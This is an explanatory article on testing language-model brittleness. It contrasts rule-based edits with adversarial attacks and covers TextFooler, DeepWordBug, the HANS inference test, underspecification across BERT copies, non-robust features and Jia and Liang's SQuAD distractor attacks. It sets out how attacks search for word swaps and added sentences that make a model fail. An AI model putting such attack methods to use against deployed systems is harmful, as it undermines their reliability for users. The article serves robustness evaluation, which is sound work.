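# Adversarial attacks and rule-based transformations as tests of brittle language models

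## What brittleness is and two ways to test for it

A language model is a neural network that estimates how likely each word or word fragment is to come next in a passage. Researchers compare these models by their scores on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers. A model is brittle if it tends to switch from a right answer to a wrong one when its input changes in a way that should not affect the answer, or to keep its answer when the change should affect it. For example, a brittle model may label a film review correctly but mislabel it after someone replaces one adjective with a synonym.

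Researchers test for brittleness in two ways. A rule-based transformation is a fixed edit, such as swapping two neighbouring letters, that the tester applies to every input regardless of how the model responds. An adversarial attack searches for an edit to each input that makes a particular model fail. A model can do well on the first kind of test and fail badly on the second, and a high benchmark score doesn't guarantee that it will do well on either.

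### How a language model gets its score

Training adjusts the network's weights, the internal numbers that determine its output, to improve its predictions of the next word. *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, recounts that the text itself contains the right answers, so nobody has to label anything and companies could train on whatever they scraped from the internet. Around 2020, researchers usually adapted a model to one job by training it further on labelled examples. Thousands of film reviews labelled positive or negative, for example, would turn it into a sentiment classifier. Current models mostly skip that step and take the instructions and the question together as a prompt.

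Scoring traditionally starts from a split. Researchers collect one pile of labelled examples, train on part of it and hold back the rest as a test set. Convenience explains some of this, since one round of collecting and labelling yields both halves, but there is also a statistical reason. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, write the score as an average over the test set D:

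R̂(f) = (1/|D|) Σ ℓ(f(x), y)

Here f is the model, x an input, y its correct answer and ℓ the penalty for the model's output. If the penalty is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, R̂ is the share of wrong answers, and accuracy is 1 − R̂. Researchers want to know the expected error, R(f) = E[ℓ(f(X), Y)], the average penalty over an endless supply of fresh examples. R̂ is a sound estimate of R(f) under three conditions. The test data must be independent of the model, which rules out training on them. The examples must be drawn independently from the same distribution as the fresh ones. There must also be enough of them. On 1,000 reviews, an accuracy of 95% has a margin of error of about 1.4 percentage points either way.

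So a score of 95% supports only the claim that the model will get about 95 in 100 new reviews right if they come from the same source. It does not show how well the model handles reviews from elsewhere or how it reaches its answers. Suppose that nearly every review in a collection that mentions a certain director is positive. A classifier can then get most of those reviews right by spotting the name. The name is a shortcut, a cue that predicts the answer in a dataset but is not what the task is about. The shortcut also works on the test set, because those reviews come from the same collection.

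The data source rarely stays fixed once a model is in use. *Robustness Gym* (Goel, Rajani and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a model that detects names in news articles. It goes out of date as new names enter the news, so its original test score overstates its performance. The Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems essay adds that model rankings tend to carry over from one dataset to another, but accuracy figures do not, even between similar datasets. The independence condition is also doubtful for models trained on web-scale data, because evaluators do not know which test-like material a model has already seen.

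### One review, two edits

A perturbation is a change that a tester makes to an input to see how a model responds. *TextAttack* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020), a paper on an open-source toolkit of the same name, gives a real example. A sentiment classifier built on BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, rated "Perfect performance by the actor" positive with 99% confidence. When an attack program replaced "Perfect" with "Spotless", the classifier rated the review negative with 100% confidence. The altered review is an adversarial example, meaning a perturbed input, found by an attack, on which the model fails.

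A rule-based test edits the same review without using any information about the classifier. For example, the rule "swap the fifth and sixth letters of the longest word" produces "Perfect perfromance by the actor". The tester applies the rule to the whole test set and compares the classifier's accuracy before and after.

Both edits are label-preserving, meaning that they don't change the correct answer. *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) requires that an edit neither change the expected answer nor remove information the question needs. A model is also brittle if it misses a change that matters, and testing for this requires edits that do change the answer. For example, a classifier fails this test if it still labels a review positive after an edit makes it read "Far from perfect performance by the actor".

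Adversarial examples came from image recognition. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) found that pixel changes too faint to see could make a network misclassify every picture they tried. Text has no exact equivalent because two different strings of words can always be told apart, as Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) point out in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*.

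Attackers of text models therefore settle for text that is similar to the original. TextAttack's *What is an adversarial attack in NLP?*, a page of the toolkit's documentation, separates attacks that use a few typos to keep the text looking nearly the same from attacks that use synonyms or paraphrase to try to keep its meaning. A spellchecker can undo many of the typos, and many synonym attacks actually change the meaning. In those cases the model's new answer may be right, which would make the reported failure a false positive.

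### The parts of an attack

Morris and colleagues describe every text attack as a combination of four components. The table lists these components for TextFooler, the attack that produced "Spotless", and for the letter-swap rule.

| Component | Function | "Spotless" attack | Letter-swap rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal function | Decides whether the attack has succeeded | Any wrong label counts | Plays no part in the edit; the tester counts errors afterwards |
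| Constraints | Reject invalid edits | Similar word, same part of speech, similar sentence overall | Optional, for example "leave short words alone" |
| Transformation | Generates candidate edits | Replace a word with a near-synonym | Swap the fifth and sixth letters of the longest word |
| Search method | Queries the model and picks among candidates | Start with the most influential words | None |

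The attack first ranks the words of the review by their influence on the classifier's output. It takes the most influential word, generates a list of near-synonyms and discards those that violate a constraint. It then runs the classifier on the review with each remaining synonym substituted in. If one of these substitutions flips the label, the goal function returns "true" and the attack stops. Otherwise the attack keeps the most damaging replacement and moves to the next word. In the notation of *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples*, the attack searches for an altered version x′ of the input x such that the goal function G(F, x′) is true for the model F and every constraint Cᵢ(x, x′) holds.

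An adversarial attack needs a search method because the number of possible rewrites multiplies with each word that can be changed. If each word of a 19-word review can be kept or replaced with one of five acceptable synonyms, there are 6¹⁹ versions, about 600 trillion. No one can run them all through a classifier, so the search method largely determines how many failures an attack finds.

A rule-based test keeps the transformation, and often some constraints, but drops the search. The edits themselves can be identical. DeepWordBug, another attack in the toolkit, can also swap neighbouring letters, but unlike the letter-swap rule it uses the model's output to choose which words to edit. The toolkit's Augmenter applies transformations and constraints without a search, so it generates rule-based variants. The distinction is not always sharp. *Token-Modification Adversarial Attacks for Natural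 Language Processing* (Roth, Gao and colleagues, 2021) lists "all at once", which edits every eligible word simultaneously, as a search method, though it is effectively a rule when it doesn't use the model's output.

Attacks also differ in the access they need. A white-box attack uses the model's weights, typically to compute gradients, which estimate how much each possible edit would raise the model's error, so the attacker doesn't have to run the model on every candidate. A black-box attack sees only the model's outputs. An attacker who lacks the weights and can make only a few queries can still try transfer, which means finding adversarial examples on their own model and using them against the target. Szegedy and colleagues measured this on images of handwritten digits. Images altered to defeat one small network made a second network err 20.3% of the time, while stronger random noise caused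 the second network no errors.

Developers can also use adversarial examples for adversarial training, which means adding them to the training data with correct labels. In one experiment by Morris and colleagues, a small sentiment classifier was only 2.2% accurate under the TextFooler attack. Training against that attack raised its accuracy under attack to 29.6%, but its accuracy on ordinary reviews fell from 77.3% to 61.9%.

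### Average-case and worst-case accuracy

Rules and attacks measure different quantities. Take n inputs and m allowed variants of each, and let cᵢⱼ be 1 if the model answers variant j of input i correctly and 0 if it does not. Then:

Average-case accuracy = (1/n) Σᵢ (1/m) Σⱼ cᵢⱼ

Worst-case accuracy = (1/n) Σᵢ minⱼ cᵢⱼ

One measure is the share of correct answers over all variants. Another counts an input as correct only if the model answers all of its variants correctly, so it can never exceed the first.

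Worst-case accuracy can be much lower than average-case accuracy. Suppose each input has 20 variants and the model has an independent 5% chance of error on each. Average-case accuracy is 95%, but worst-case accuracy, the chance of getting all 20 variants right, is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. With 100 variants it would be about 0.6%. A worst-case figure therefore means little unless the tester states which perturbations were allowed.

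Real errors are not independent, though. They cluster on the same reviews, because some reviews are hard in any wording and others are easy in every wording. If the model never errs on 90% of the reviews and errs half the time on the variants of the remaining 10%, the average is still 95%, but the worst case is just over 90%. Errors could in principle be negatively correlated instead. If the model failed on exactly one variant of every review, the average would again be 95%, but the worst case would be zero. An average of 95% is therefore compatible with any worst case from 0 to 95%.

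Measurements suggest that errors cluster on particular questions. Romanou and colleagues split the variance in a model's correctness into variance from stable differences between questions and variance from rewording the same question. In the independent-error example, rewording would account for all of the variance. In their data, it accounted for at most about half, close to the 53% in the example with 10% hard reviews. The true gap between average and worst case is therefore usually smaller than the independence calculation suggests.

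A rule-based test directly estimates average accuracy on the edits that its rule produces. An attack gives only an upper bound on worst-case accuracy, because its search may miss an edit that would have worked. The TextAttack documentation gives results for DeepWordBug against an older type of neural network on 200 film reviews. The classifier got 157 of them right (78.5%), and the attack found an adversarial example for 128 of those 157. Its success rate was therefore 81.5%, which leaves out the 43 reviews that the classifier had already got wrong. The attack failed on the other 29 reviews, so the classifier's accuracy under attack was 29 out of 200, or 14.5%, and its worst-case accuracy for those edits is at most that. A successful attack took about 33 queries on average, while a rule-based test takes one query for each variant.

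Image recognition networks had already shown a stark contrast between random noise and noise chosen to cause errors. Szegedy and colleagues covered digits in random noise so heavy that people could hardly read them, and a network still classified 51% correctly. Noise chosen to cause errors reduced accuracy to zero at about a sixteenth of that strength.

Mainstream benchmarks have recently begun to measure something close to worst-case performance. Google's *We're launching Humanity's First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* (2026) introduces a benchmark of 544 everyday questions that measures whether a model can solve a task and slight variations of it every time. The questions use text and images and cover 20 basic abilities. Google reports that the leading models made significant progress on them in the six months before the launch.

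### Metamorphic relations

Both formulas require the tester to know the right answers. Software engineers had long worked with programs whose output was hard to check, and Chen, Cheung and Yiu (1998), in *Metamorphic Testing*, proposed checking pairs of outputs against each other instead. One of their examples is a program that finds the shortest route between two points in a network. Verifying that a route is the shortest is impractical on a large network. But if every link runs both ways, the distance from A to B must equal the distance from B to A. A tester who swaps the endpoints and gets a different distance has found a bug without knowing the correct distance.

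The link between the two runs is a metamorphic relation. Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025), in *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, write it as an implication:

Rᵢ(x₁, x₂) ⇒ Rₒ(f(x₁), f(x₂))

If the inputs are related by Rᵢ, the outputs must be related by Rₒ. For a label-preserving edit, Rₒ is equality. In one test, GPT-4 had to decide whether one sentence followed from another, and it gave different verdicts before and after a paraphrase, so at least one verdict was wrong.

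The simplest relation requires the outputs to be equal. Cho and colleagues collected 191 relations from 44 earlier papers, and several of those for sentiment instead require the output to change. Replacing a full stop with an exclamation mark should make the sentiment stronger, and adding a negation should change the label. These relations let a rule-based test catch a model that ignores a change that should affect its output.

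The method misses some errors, since a model that gives the same wrong answer twice satisfies an equality relation. It also produces false positives. Cho and colleagues ran about 561,000 tests on three language models and recorded violations in 18% of cases on average, but when they checked 937 violations by hand, only about 60% were genuine errors. Most of the false positives occurred because it is hard to edit natural language by rule while preserving the intended relation. Using a language model to make the edits did not eliminate them.

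## Why high scores hide brittleness, as shown by the HANS test of sentence inference

A shortcut that also works on the test set, like the director's name in the film reviews, can hide a model's failures on very simple inputs. A well-known example comes from natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another.

### Sentence inference and the MNLI benchmark

Each question consists of a premise and a hypothesis. The correct label is "entailment" if the hypothesis must be true whenever the premise is, "contradiction" if it must then be false, and "neutral" if the premise does not settle the matter. The premise "You outwitted me" contradicts the hypothesis "You have never outwitted me". With the premise "I live in Carrollton", the hypothesis "I have a house in Carrollton" is neutral, because the speaker might live in a flat.

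MNLI (Multi-Genre Natural Language Inference) is a benchmark of premise-hypothesis pairs, with 392,702 in its training set. Crowd workers read each premise and wrote one hypothesis for each label. Around 2019, researchers relied heavily on MNLI to compare models. BERT scored 84% after fine-tuning (further training on labelled examples), while crowd workers scored 92%.

### Three suspected shortcuts

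McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, suspected that models earned such scores partly by matching words between the two sentences. They built a test set, HANS (Heuristic Analysis for NLI Systems), around three shortcuts, each a rule for when to answer "entailment". For each rule, the table gives an example where the rule is wrong and BERT's accuracy.

| Shortcut: answer "entailment" if the hypothesis... | Premise and hypothesis where the rule is wrong | BERT, rule right | BERT, rule wrong |
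|---|---|---|---|
| uses only words from the premise (lexical overlap) | "The doctor visited the lawyer." / "The lawyer visited the doctor." | 95% | 16% |
| is an unbroken run of words from the premise (subsequence) | "The doctor near the actor danced." / "The actor danced." | 99% | 4% |
| is a complete grammatical unit of the premise (constituent) | "If the artist slept, the actor ran." / "The artist slept." | 98% | 16% |

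HANS sentences come from templates. One subsequence template pairs the premise "The [noun 1] [preposition] the [noun 2] [verb]" with the hypothesis "The [noun 2] [verb]", which produces pairs such as "The lawyer by the actor ran" and "The actor ran". Each shortcut has five templates on which it gives the right answer and five on which it fails. Each template generates 1,000 pairs, for a total of 30,000. McCoy and colleagues chose nouns and verbs that combine plausibly, so that a model could not reject a hypothesis just because it sounded odd. They also used only verbs that occur at least 50 times in the MNLI training set in the relevant constructions.

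HANS is a rule-based test because it generates sentence pairs from templates without using the model under test, although it creates new pairs instead of editing existing ones. It merges the labels "contradiction" and "neutral" into "non-entailment" because the boundary between them was often unclear for these sentences.

BERT answered "entailment" almost every time. Its accuracy averaged about 55% over the six groups in the table, barely above the 50% a program would get by always giving that answer. On pairs that swap subject and object, like the doctor and the lawyer, BERT scored 0%. Swapping the two nouns should change the answer, but BERT still answered "entailment". Three older types of network also got most of the misleading cases wrong.

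The HANS sentences are somewhat harder for people than MNLI's, but that does not explain BERT's pattern of errors. Three linguists unfamiliar with the project averaged 97% accuracy, and 95 crowd workers averaged 76%. The crowd workers were about equally accurate on entailment (75%) and non-entailment (77%), whereas BERT was nearly perfect on entailment and far below chance on non-entailment.

### How training rewards a shortcut

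The three rules are usually right on the MNLI training data. McCoy and colleagues found 2,158 training pairs that support the lexical overlap rule and 261 that contradict it, so the rule is right 89% of the time when it applies. The subsequence rule has 1,274 supporting pairs and 72 contradicting ones, and the constituent rule has 1,004 and 58, so both are right about 95% of the time.

A correct answer lowers the average penalty by the same amount whether the model matched words or worked out who did what to whom. A model that always follows the overlap rule gets only 261 of the 392,702 training pairs wrong, or 0.07%. Training therefore puts little pressure on the model to abandon the rule.

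Even those 261 pairs may not lead a model to drop the overlap rule. In 133 of them, the premise contains a negation that the hypothesis lacks, as in "I don't care" and "I care". A model can get these right with a second shortcut, treating a missing negation as a sign of contradiction, and still use the overlap rule everywhere else. That leaves 128 pairs, or about one in 3,000.

The test data do not reveal the problem because they have the same mix of pairs as the training data. MNLI's development set, which researchers often use for testing, has 9,815 pairs. If pairs that contradict a rule are as rare there as in training, the set contains six or seven of them, and a model that gets them all wrong loses less than a tenth of a percentage point in accuracy. In HANS, half of the pairs contradict a rule.

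The crowd workers' writing habits left other shortcuts in the data. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, trained a simple word-counting classifier on the hypotheses alone. The correct label depends on the premise, so without it the classifier should do no better than always guessing the most common label, which is right about 35% of the time. It scored about 53% on MNLI and 67% on SNLI, an older dataset built the same way from image captions.

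Workers tended to write contradictions by adding a negation. Given a premise about a woman selling bamboo sticks, one wrote that she "is not taking money for any of her sticks". "Nobody", "no", "never" and "nothing" therefore became signs of contradiction. For entailments, workers often replaced specific words with general ones, such as "dog" with "animal", or deleted words from the premise. In SNLI, 8.8% of entailed hypotheses consist entirely of words from their premise, compared with 0.2% of other hypotheses, which helps explain why the overlap rule works.

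Gururangan and colleagues then split the test pairs into an easy set, which the hypothesis-only classifier had labelled correctly, and a hard set, which it had mislabelled. The strongest of three full models scored 87.6% on the easy MNLI pairs and 64.1% on the hard ones. A model that used only the classifier's cues would have scored zero on the hard set, so the full model was also using other information. But its overall score of 77% overstated how well it did without those cues.

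According to *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024), hypothesis-only classifiers also do well on inference datasets written by language models instead of crowd workers. A classifier trained on one model's sentences works better on another model's sentences than on SNLI, which suggests that the models' sentences have similar patterns.

### Adding the missing examples

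If the failure came from a shortage of training examples that contradict the shortcuts, adding more should fix it. McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 new pairs from the HANS templates to the MNLI training set, an increase of about 8%. BERT's accuracy rose to 100% in all six HANS groups. It unlearned the shortcuts without any visible loss of accuracy on MNLI, where it scored 84.4% with the added pairs and 84.1% without them.

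BERT might have memorised the templates, so the researchers repeated the experiment with some templates left out of training. BERT scored 100% on subject-object swaps that it had not trained on, up from 0%. But when the extra data included passive premises that did not entail the hypothesis and none that did, BERT misclassified every passive premise that did entail the hypothesis. It had probably learned a new shortcut, that a passive premise means non-entailment.

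The benefit extended only partly to another dataset, which contained comparisons such as "the cat is not more nasty than the dog". Accuracy on short non-entailed pairs rose from 28% to 73%, but accuracy on long ones rose only from 26% to 33%.

Removing examples that support a shortcut seems less effective than adding examples that contradict it. *Mitigating Shortcut Learning with InterpoLated Learning* (2025) describes a version of MNLI that omits both entailment pairs with high word overlap and contradiction pairs with a negation in the hypothesis. A model trained in the ordinary way on the remaining pairs scored 54.3% on HANS. It also scored only 58.9% on MNLI, so it may have learned too little about the task for the comparison to be informative. The paper's training method reached 71.9% on HANS with the same data.

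Training methods meant to reduce shortcut use have also had partial success. In *UNMASK* (2026), BERT with ordinary training scored about 10%, 1% and 5% on the misleading overlap, subsequence and constituent cases. The method with the best overall HANS score for BERT raised these figures to 55%, 19% and 35%, but the overlap result varied widely between runs.

### One hundred copies of BERT

The HANS result for BERT came from a single fine-tuned model. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, repeated the fine-tuning 100 times. All the models started from the same pretrained weights and were trained on the same MNLI pairs. They differed only in the random initial weights of the classifier on top of BERT and in the order of the training examples.

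The copies were almost indistinguishable on MNLI. Their accuracy ranged from 83.6% to 84.8%, and any two agreed on 93.1% of the labels on average. But on the HANS pairs where the overlap rule is wrong, accuracy ranged from 5% to 55%. On subject-object swaps, it ranged from 0% to 66% and averaged 19%.

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues call the cause underspecification. Their paper, *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020), defines a training procedure as underspecified if it could return many models with nearly the same expected error on data from the same source as the training data. If those models behave differently on other data, no one can tell from the test score which one the procedure returned. A model that matches words and one that parses the sentence can get almost the same MNLI score, and the random seed helps determine which one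 training produces.

D'Amour and colleagues repeated the experiment with a larger BERT. They pretrained it five times with different seeds and fine-tuned each version 20 times. MNLI accuracy varied by only one percentage point, and its rank correlation with HANS accuracy was 0.07, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means identical rankings. Choosing the model with the best MNLI score would not have helped find the best model on HANS. The correlation was about 0.4 for a test with misspellings, which break words into unfamiliar pieces. These correlations apply to models with almost equal MNLI scores, so MNLI may still help tell a weak model from a much stronger one.

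The copies also seem to fall into distinct groups. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes later work by Juneja and colleagues, who found that copies that did relatively well on the overlap cases lie in a different low-error region of the space of possible weights from copies that failed. Training can end in either region, and MNLI accuracy is about the same in both.

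Randomness explains less about the other shortcuts. All 100 copies failed on the misleading subsequence cases, scoring between 1% and 14%. D'Amour and colleagues distinguish underspecification from cases where the best possible test score requires a misleading cue. In one study of skin lesions, doctors had drawn ink marks around the suspicious ones, and a model needed those marks to get the best score. A model can get the best score on MNLI without the shortcuts, because one that parsed every sentence correctly would also get the pairs that support them right. A more likely explanation is that word matching is easier to learn, and the data contain too few counterexamples to push models beyond it.

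### Predictive features that break easily

A rival account starts from adversarial examples in image recognition. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argue that networks use patterns that really do predict the answer, but that small changes can reverse. They treat a feature as a function f that assigns a number to each input x. With two classes, y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if it correlates with the right answer:

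E[y · f(x)] ≥ ρ, for some ρ > 0

It is robustly useful if the correlation survives the most damaging change δ in an allowed set Δ(x):

E[min over δ in Δ(x) of y · f(x + δ)] ≥ γ, for some γ > 0

A non-robust feature meets the first condition but not the second. Ordinary training rewards any feature that reduces the average penalty, whether or not it is robust. An attacker can then alter the non-robust features without changing anything a person would notice.

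To test this, Ilyas and colleagues altered the training images of CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes. They applied a faint adversarial change to each picture so that a standard network would assign it to another class, then relabelled it with that class. A picture that still looked like a dog might now be labelled "cat". They trained a new network on these pictures and tested it on ordinary ones.

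The new network got 63.3% of the ordinary test pictures right when the researchers had chosen the new labels at random, which suggests that the faint changes exploited more than quirks of the original network. In a stricter version, the researchers gave each class one fixed wrong label, so a network that learned from the visible shapes would consistently answer wrongly. Accuracy was still 43.7%, compared with 10% for guessing and 95.3% for normal training.

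The account also explains why adversarial examples transfer between networks: networks that learn the same fragile features should fail on the same altered inputs. Ilyas and colleagues compared five network designs and found that the designs that learned most from the relabelled pictures were also the most vulnerable to adversarial examples made for the original network.

Non-robust features do not explain every adversarial example. Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge that Preetum Nakkiran constructed some that do not transfer to other networks and cannot be used to train a new network to classify ordinary pictures. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls such cases "adversarial bugs", meaning blind spots in one set of weights.

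The two accounts lead to different expectations about the weaknesses of separately trained models. Underspecification implies that models with equal scores can have different weaknesses, as the copies of BERT did on the overlap cases. Shared non-robust features imply common weaknesses, as when an adversarial image made for one model also fools another. The copies of BERT all failed on the subsequence cases, so copies of a text model can share a weakness too, and the two mechanisms may well operate together.

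The effect of a repair on ordinary accuracy provides further evidence. If a model depends on features that predict the answer, giving them up should reduce that accuracy. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) notes that this happened with images, where removing non-robust features from the training pictures made networks less vulnerable but also less accurate on natural pictures. BERT lost no MNLI accuracy when it unlearned the HANS shortcuts, which fits underspecification better. But the sentiment classifier that Morris and colleagues trained against TextFooler did lose accuracy on ordinary reviews. That loss fits the features account, though training on synonym swaps that changed the meaning could also have caused it.

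Ilyas and colleagues experimented only on images, and their account carries over to text only in part. The word "not" in an MNLI hypothesis meets their definition of a non-robust feature, since it predicts contradiction and an editor can easily add or delete it. But it predicts contradiction largely because of the crowd workers' habits. The CIFAR-10 experiment cannot rule out a similar origin for its features, because the test pictures came from the same collection as the training pictures.

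Direct evidence from text attacks is weaker. *Improving the Adversarial Robustness of NLP Models by Information Bottleneck* (2022) adds a layer to BERT that limits how much information reaches the classifier. Accuracy on TextFooler's adversarial examples rose from 2.7% to 37.1%. The paper attributes the gain to removing non-robust features, but only as an assumption.

The account also addresses a different kind of failure from the one in HANS. Non-robust features explain why a model changes its answer when it shouldn't, but BERT's mistake was to keep the same answer after a subject-object swap.

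### Shortcut use in current models

Large language models can attempt HANS without fine-tuning, but their scores depend on the prompt. In *Lost in Inference*, Madaan, Esiobu and colleagues (2024) tested Llama 3.1 and Mistral models that had not been trained to follow instructions. The models did poorly on HANS and MNLI without worked examples in the prompt, but even one example helped considerably. Larger models generally did better. The researchers also checked 40 of the largest Llama model's MNLI errors by hand and found some ambiguity in every case, so people might also disagree on many of the questions it still got wrong.

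Small models can still score close to chance on HANS. *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models* (2026) reports 52.3% accuracy for Gemma 3 1B, a Google model with about one billion parameters. A model that answered at random would score about the same, so this figure alone does not show that Gemma uses the overlap rule.

Stronger models do well on a related test that asks whether a syllogism's conclusion follows from its premises, regardless of whether the conclusion is plausible. In *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives* (2025), six of 14 models judged validity correctly more than 95% of the time, and Gemini 2.5 Flash reached 99.6%. Two small Llama models gave answers that matched the conclusion's plausibility more often than its validity, which suggests that they used plausibility as a shortcut.

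Language models can also learn shortcuts that link a sentence pattern to a topic. In *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) give the example of a model that answers "France" to "Where is Paris located?" and also to the nonsensical "Quickly sit Paris clouded?", which has the same sequence of parts of speech. They fine-tuned OLMo 2, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, on facts in which each type of relation had its own sentence pattern. The 13-billion-parameter version completed 94% of the facts correctly with the usual pattern but 40% with a pattern from another topic. Replacing key words with their antonyms made little difference as long as the pattern stayed the same.

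The researchers built this link into the training data, so the experiment shows that models can learn such a shortcut but doesn't measure how often they do. Results for models without this extra training were mixed. On a sentiment task, OLMo 2's accuracy with synonym-substituted prompts fell from 85% to 48% when the pattern came from another topic. On an inference task, Llama 4 Maverick's accuracy fell only from 84% to 81%.

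The most recent evidence on sentence inference comes from Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026), in *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, who deleted words that people need in order to answer. They removed every noun from the test pairs and measured how much of each model's advantage over guessing remained:

R = 100 × (accuracy after deletion − chance) / (original accuracy − chance)

Seven language models that answered directly, including DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GPT-4o, kept 36% to 70% of their advantage on MNLI. They kept only 14% to 29% on ANLI, a benchmark whose annotators wrote hypotheses to fool strong models and so left fewer cues. Grok 4.7, which reasons before it answers, kept similar shares on MNLI (43%) and ANLI (38%), although it answered only 400 questions from each.

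Talman and Chatzikyriakidis also created new pairs from recent Wikipedia text, so that the models could not have memorised them. Some pairs followed MNLI's writing style, and others avoided its best-known cues. With the nouns removed, all eight models kept more of their advantage on the MNLI-style pairs (50% to 75%) than on the others (37% to 57%). When the researchers left only the nouns and verbs, which removed cue words such as "not" and "never", the seven models tested kept more of their advantage on the pairs that avoided MNLI's cues.

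Yet on the intact cue-free pairs, all eight models scored between 93% and 98%. Current models can therefore draw these inferences without the familiar cues, though they also use them when available. The new pairs were easier than MNLI's, and in most cases only one volunteer checked each label. The cue-free hypotheses were also longer, so the absence of cues may not fully explain the difference between the two sets.

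## Distracting sentences in reading and reasoning questions

Word matching had already caused failures in reading comprehension two years before HANS. In *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, Jia and Liang (2017) added a misleading sentence to the end of a paragraph and asked models a question about the paragraph. They wrote some of these distractors by rule and found others by searching for text that made a particular model fail. They tested both methods on the same models and questions, so the results show how much the search adds.

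### An added sentence in SQuAD

SQuAD, the Stanford Question Answering Dataset, has 107,785 questions about paragraphs from Wikipedia. Every answer is a run of words in the paragraph. The usual score is F1, which gives partial credit for an answer that overlaps with the correct one:

F1 = 2pr / (p + r)

Here p is the share of the model's words that appear in the correct answer, and r is the share of the correct answer's words that the model gave. Answering "Elway" instead of "John Elway" gives p = 1 and r = 1/2, so F1 is 0.67, or 67 on a scale of 100. In 2017 the best model averaged 84.7 and people averaged 91.2.

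According to one SQuAD paragraph, John Elway won Super Bowl XXXIII at the age of 38. A model called BiDAF correctly answered "John Elway" to the question "What is the name of the quarterback who was 38 in Super Bowl XXXIII?" Jia and Liang then added this sentence to the paragraph: "Quarterback Jeff Dean had jersey number 37 in Champ Bowl XXXIV." BiDAF changed its answer to "Jeff Dean", even though the added sentence is about a different player, number and game and doesn't change the right answer.

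Jia and Liang call this weakness overstability. BiDAF treated a sentence about something else as if it answered the question, much as BERT ignored the subject-object swaps in HANS. The "Spotless" attack exploited the opposite weakness, oversensitivity.

### Rules and searches for writing distractors

Jia and Liang's main method, AddSent, has four steps. Their example starts from the question "What ABC division handles domestic television distribution?"

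1. Alter the question. A program replaces nouns and adjectives with antonyms, and names and numbers with similar ones. The result is "What NBC division handles foreign television distribution?"
2. Invent a false answer of the same type as the real one. Jia and Liang prepared a stock answer for each of 26 types, and this question gets "Central Park".
3. Turn both into a statement. About 50 grammatical rules do this, and here they produce "The NBC division of Central Park handles foreign television distribution."
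4. Have people correct it. Five crowd workers each edit the sentence, and three others reject versions that are ungrammatical or that contradict the correct answer.

This leaves up to five approved sentences. AddSent runs the model on each and keeps the one that gives the lowest score, which makes it a small black-box attack. A variant called AddOneSent picks an approved sentence at random without running the model, so it is a rule-based transformation.

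AddAny adds words without regard to grammar. It starts with ten random common words and revises them one position at a time. At each position it tries 20 random common words and every word of the question, then keeps the word that gives the lowest expected F1 score, calculated from the model's answer probabilities. This can take thousands of queries per question and produces gibberish. AddCommon runs the same search but tries only common words.

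Jia and Liang used 1,000 SQuAD questions. They ran all four methods on the single and combined versions of two networks, BiDAF and Match-LSTM. They also ran AddSent and AddOneSent on 12 other published models.

| Added text | Use of the model under test | F1, four models | F1, all 16 models | F1, people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 75.7 | 75.4 | 92.6 |
| AddOneSent | None | 43.4 | 46.6 | 89.2 |
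| AddSent | Picks the worst of up to five sentences | 31.3 | 36.4 | 79.5 |
| AddCommon | Guides a search over common words | 46.1 | not run | not run |
| AddAny | Guides a search over common words and the question's words | 6.7 | not run | not run |

All the models did poorly under AddSent, with a best score of 46.6. When BiDAF and Match-LSTM failed, they took their answer from the added sentence 96.6% of the time.

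Their successes also suggest word matching. The combined version of BiDAF withstood AddSent more often when the question was short. AddSent always changes at least one word of the question, which in a short question may remove most of its overlap with the distractor. Four consecutive words of the question appeared in the original paragraph in 41.5% of the model's successes and 21.0% of its failures.

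The distractors rarely gave a reader good reason to change the answer. Jia and Liang read 100 of the sentences that had made BiDAF fail and found one that could count as answering the question, because the program had replaced "Muslim" with "Islamic". They also checked 100 of AddAny's word strings and found none that contradicted the right answer.

### What consulting the model adds

Across the 16 models, AddOneSent reduced the average score by 28.8 points and AddSent by 39.0. About three quarters of AddSent's reduction therefore required no access to the model, and the remaining 10 points came from choosing among at most five sentences. The difference between the two attacks was 7 to 13 points for every model.

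People's scores differed by almost as much between the two tests, 9.7 points, but for another reason. A separate group of three crowd workers answered each question for each version of the paragraph, and the AddSent score used the worst result. People make occasional slips, so the worst of several groups will score lower even if the added sentence misleads nobody. When people went wrong under AddSent, they answered from the added sentence in only 27.3% of cases. AddOneSent, which lowered people's scores by 3.4 points, is the better measure of how much the distractors confuse them.

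Sentences that AddSent chose for one model also lowered other models' scores more than randomly chosen sentences did. When the researchers gave each of the four models sentences chosen for one of the other three, the scores averaged 36.1, compared with 43.4 for randomly chosen sentences and 31.3 for sentences chosen for the model itself. About 60% of the extra drop from targeting a model therefore transferred to the others.

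AddAny's word strings transferred less well. The four models averaged 6.7 on strings made for them and 51.0 on strings made for another of the four, so the search evidently found many weaknesses specific to one network. The words of the question still mattered a great deal. AddCommon, which could not use them, did slightly less damage than AddOneSent, even though AddCommon made thousands of queries.

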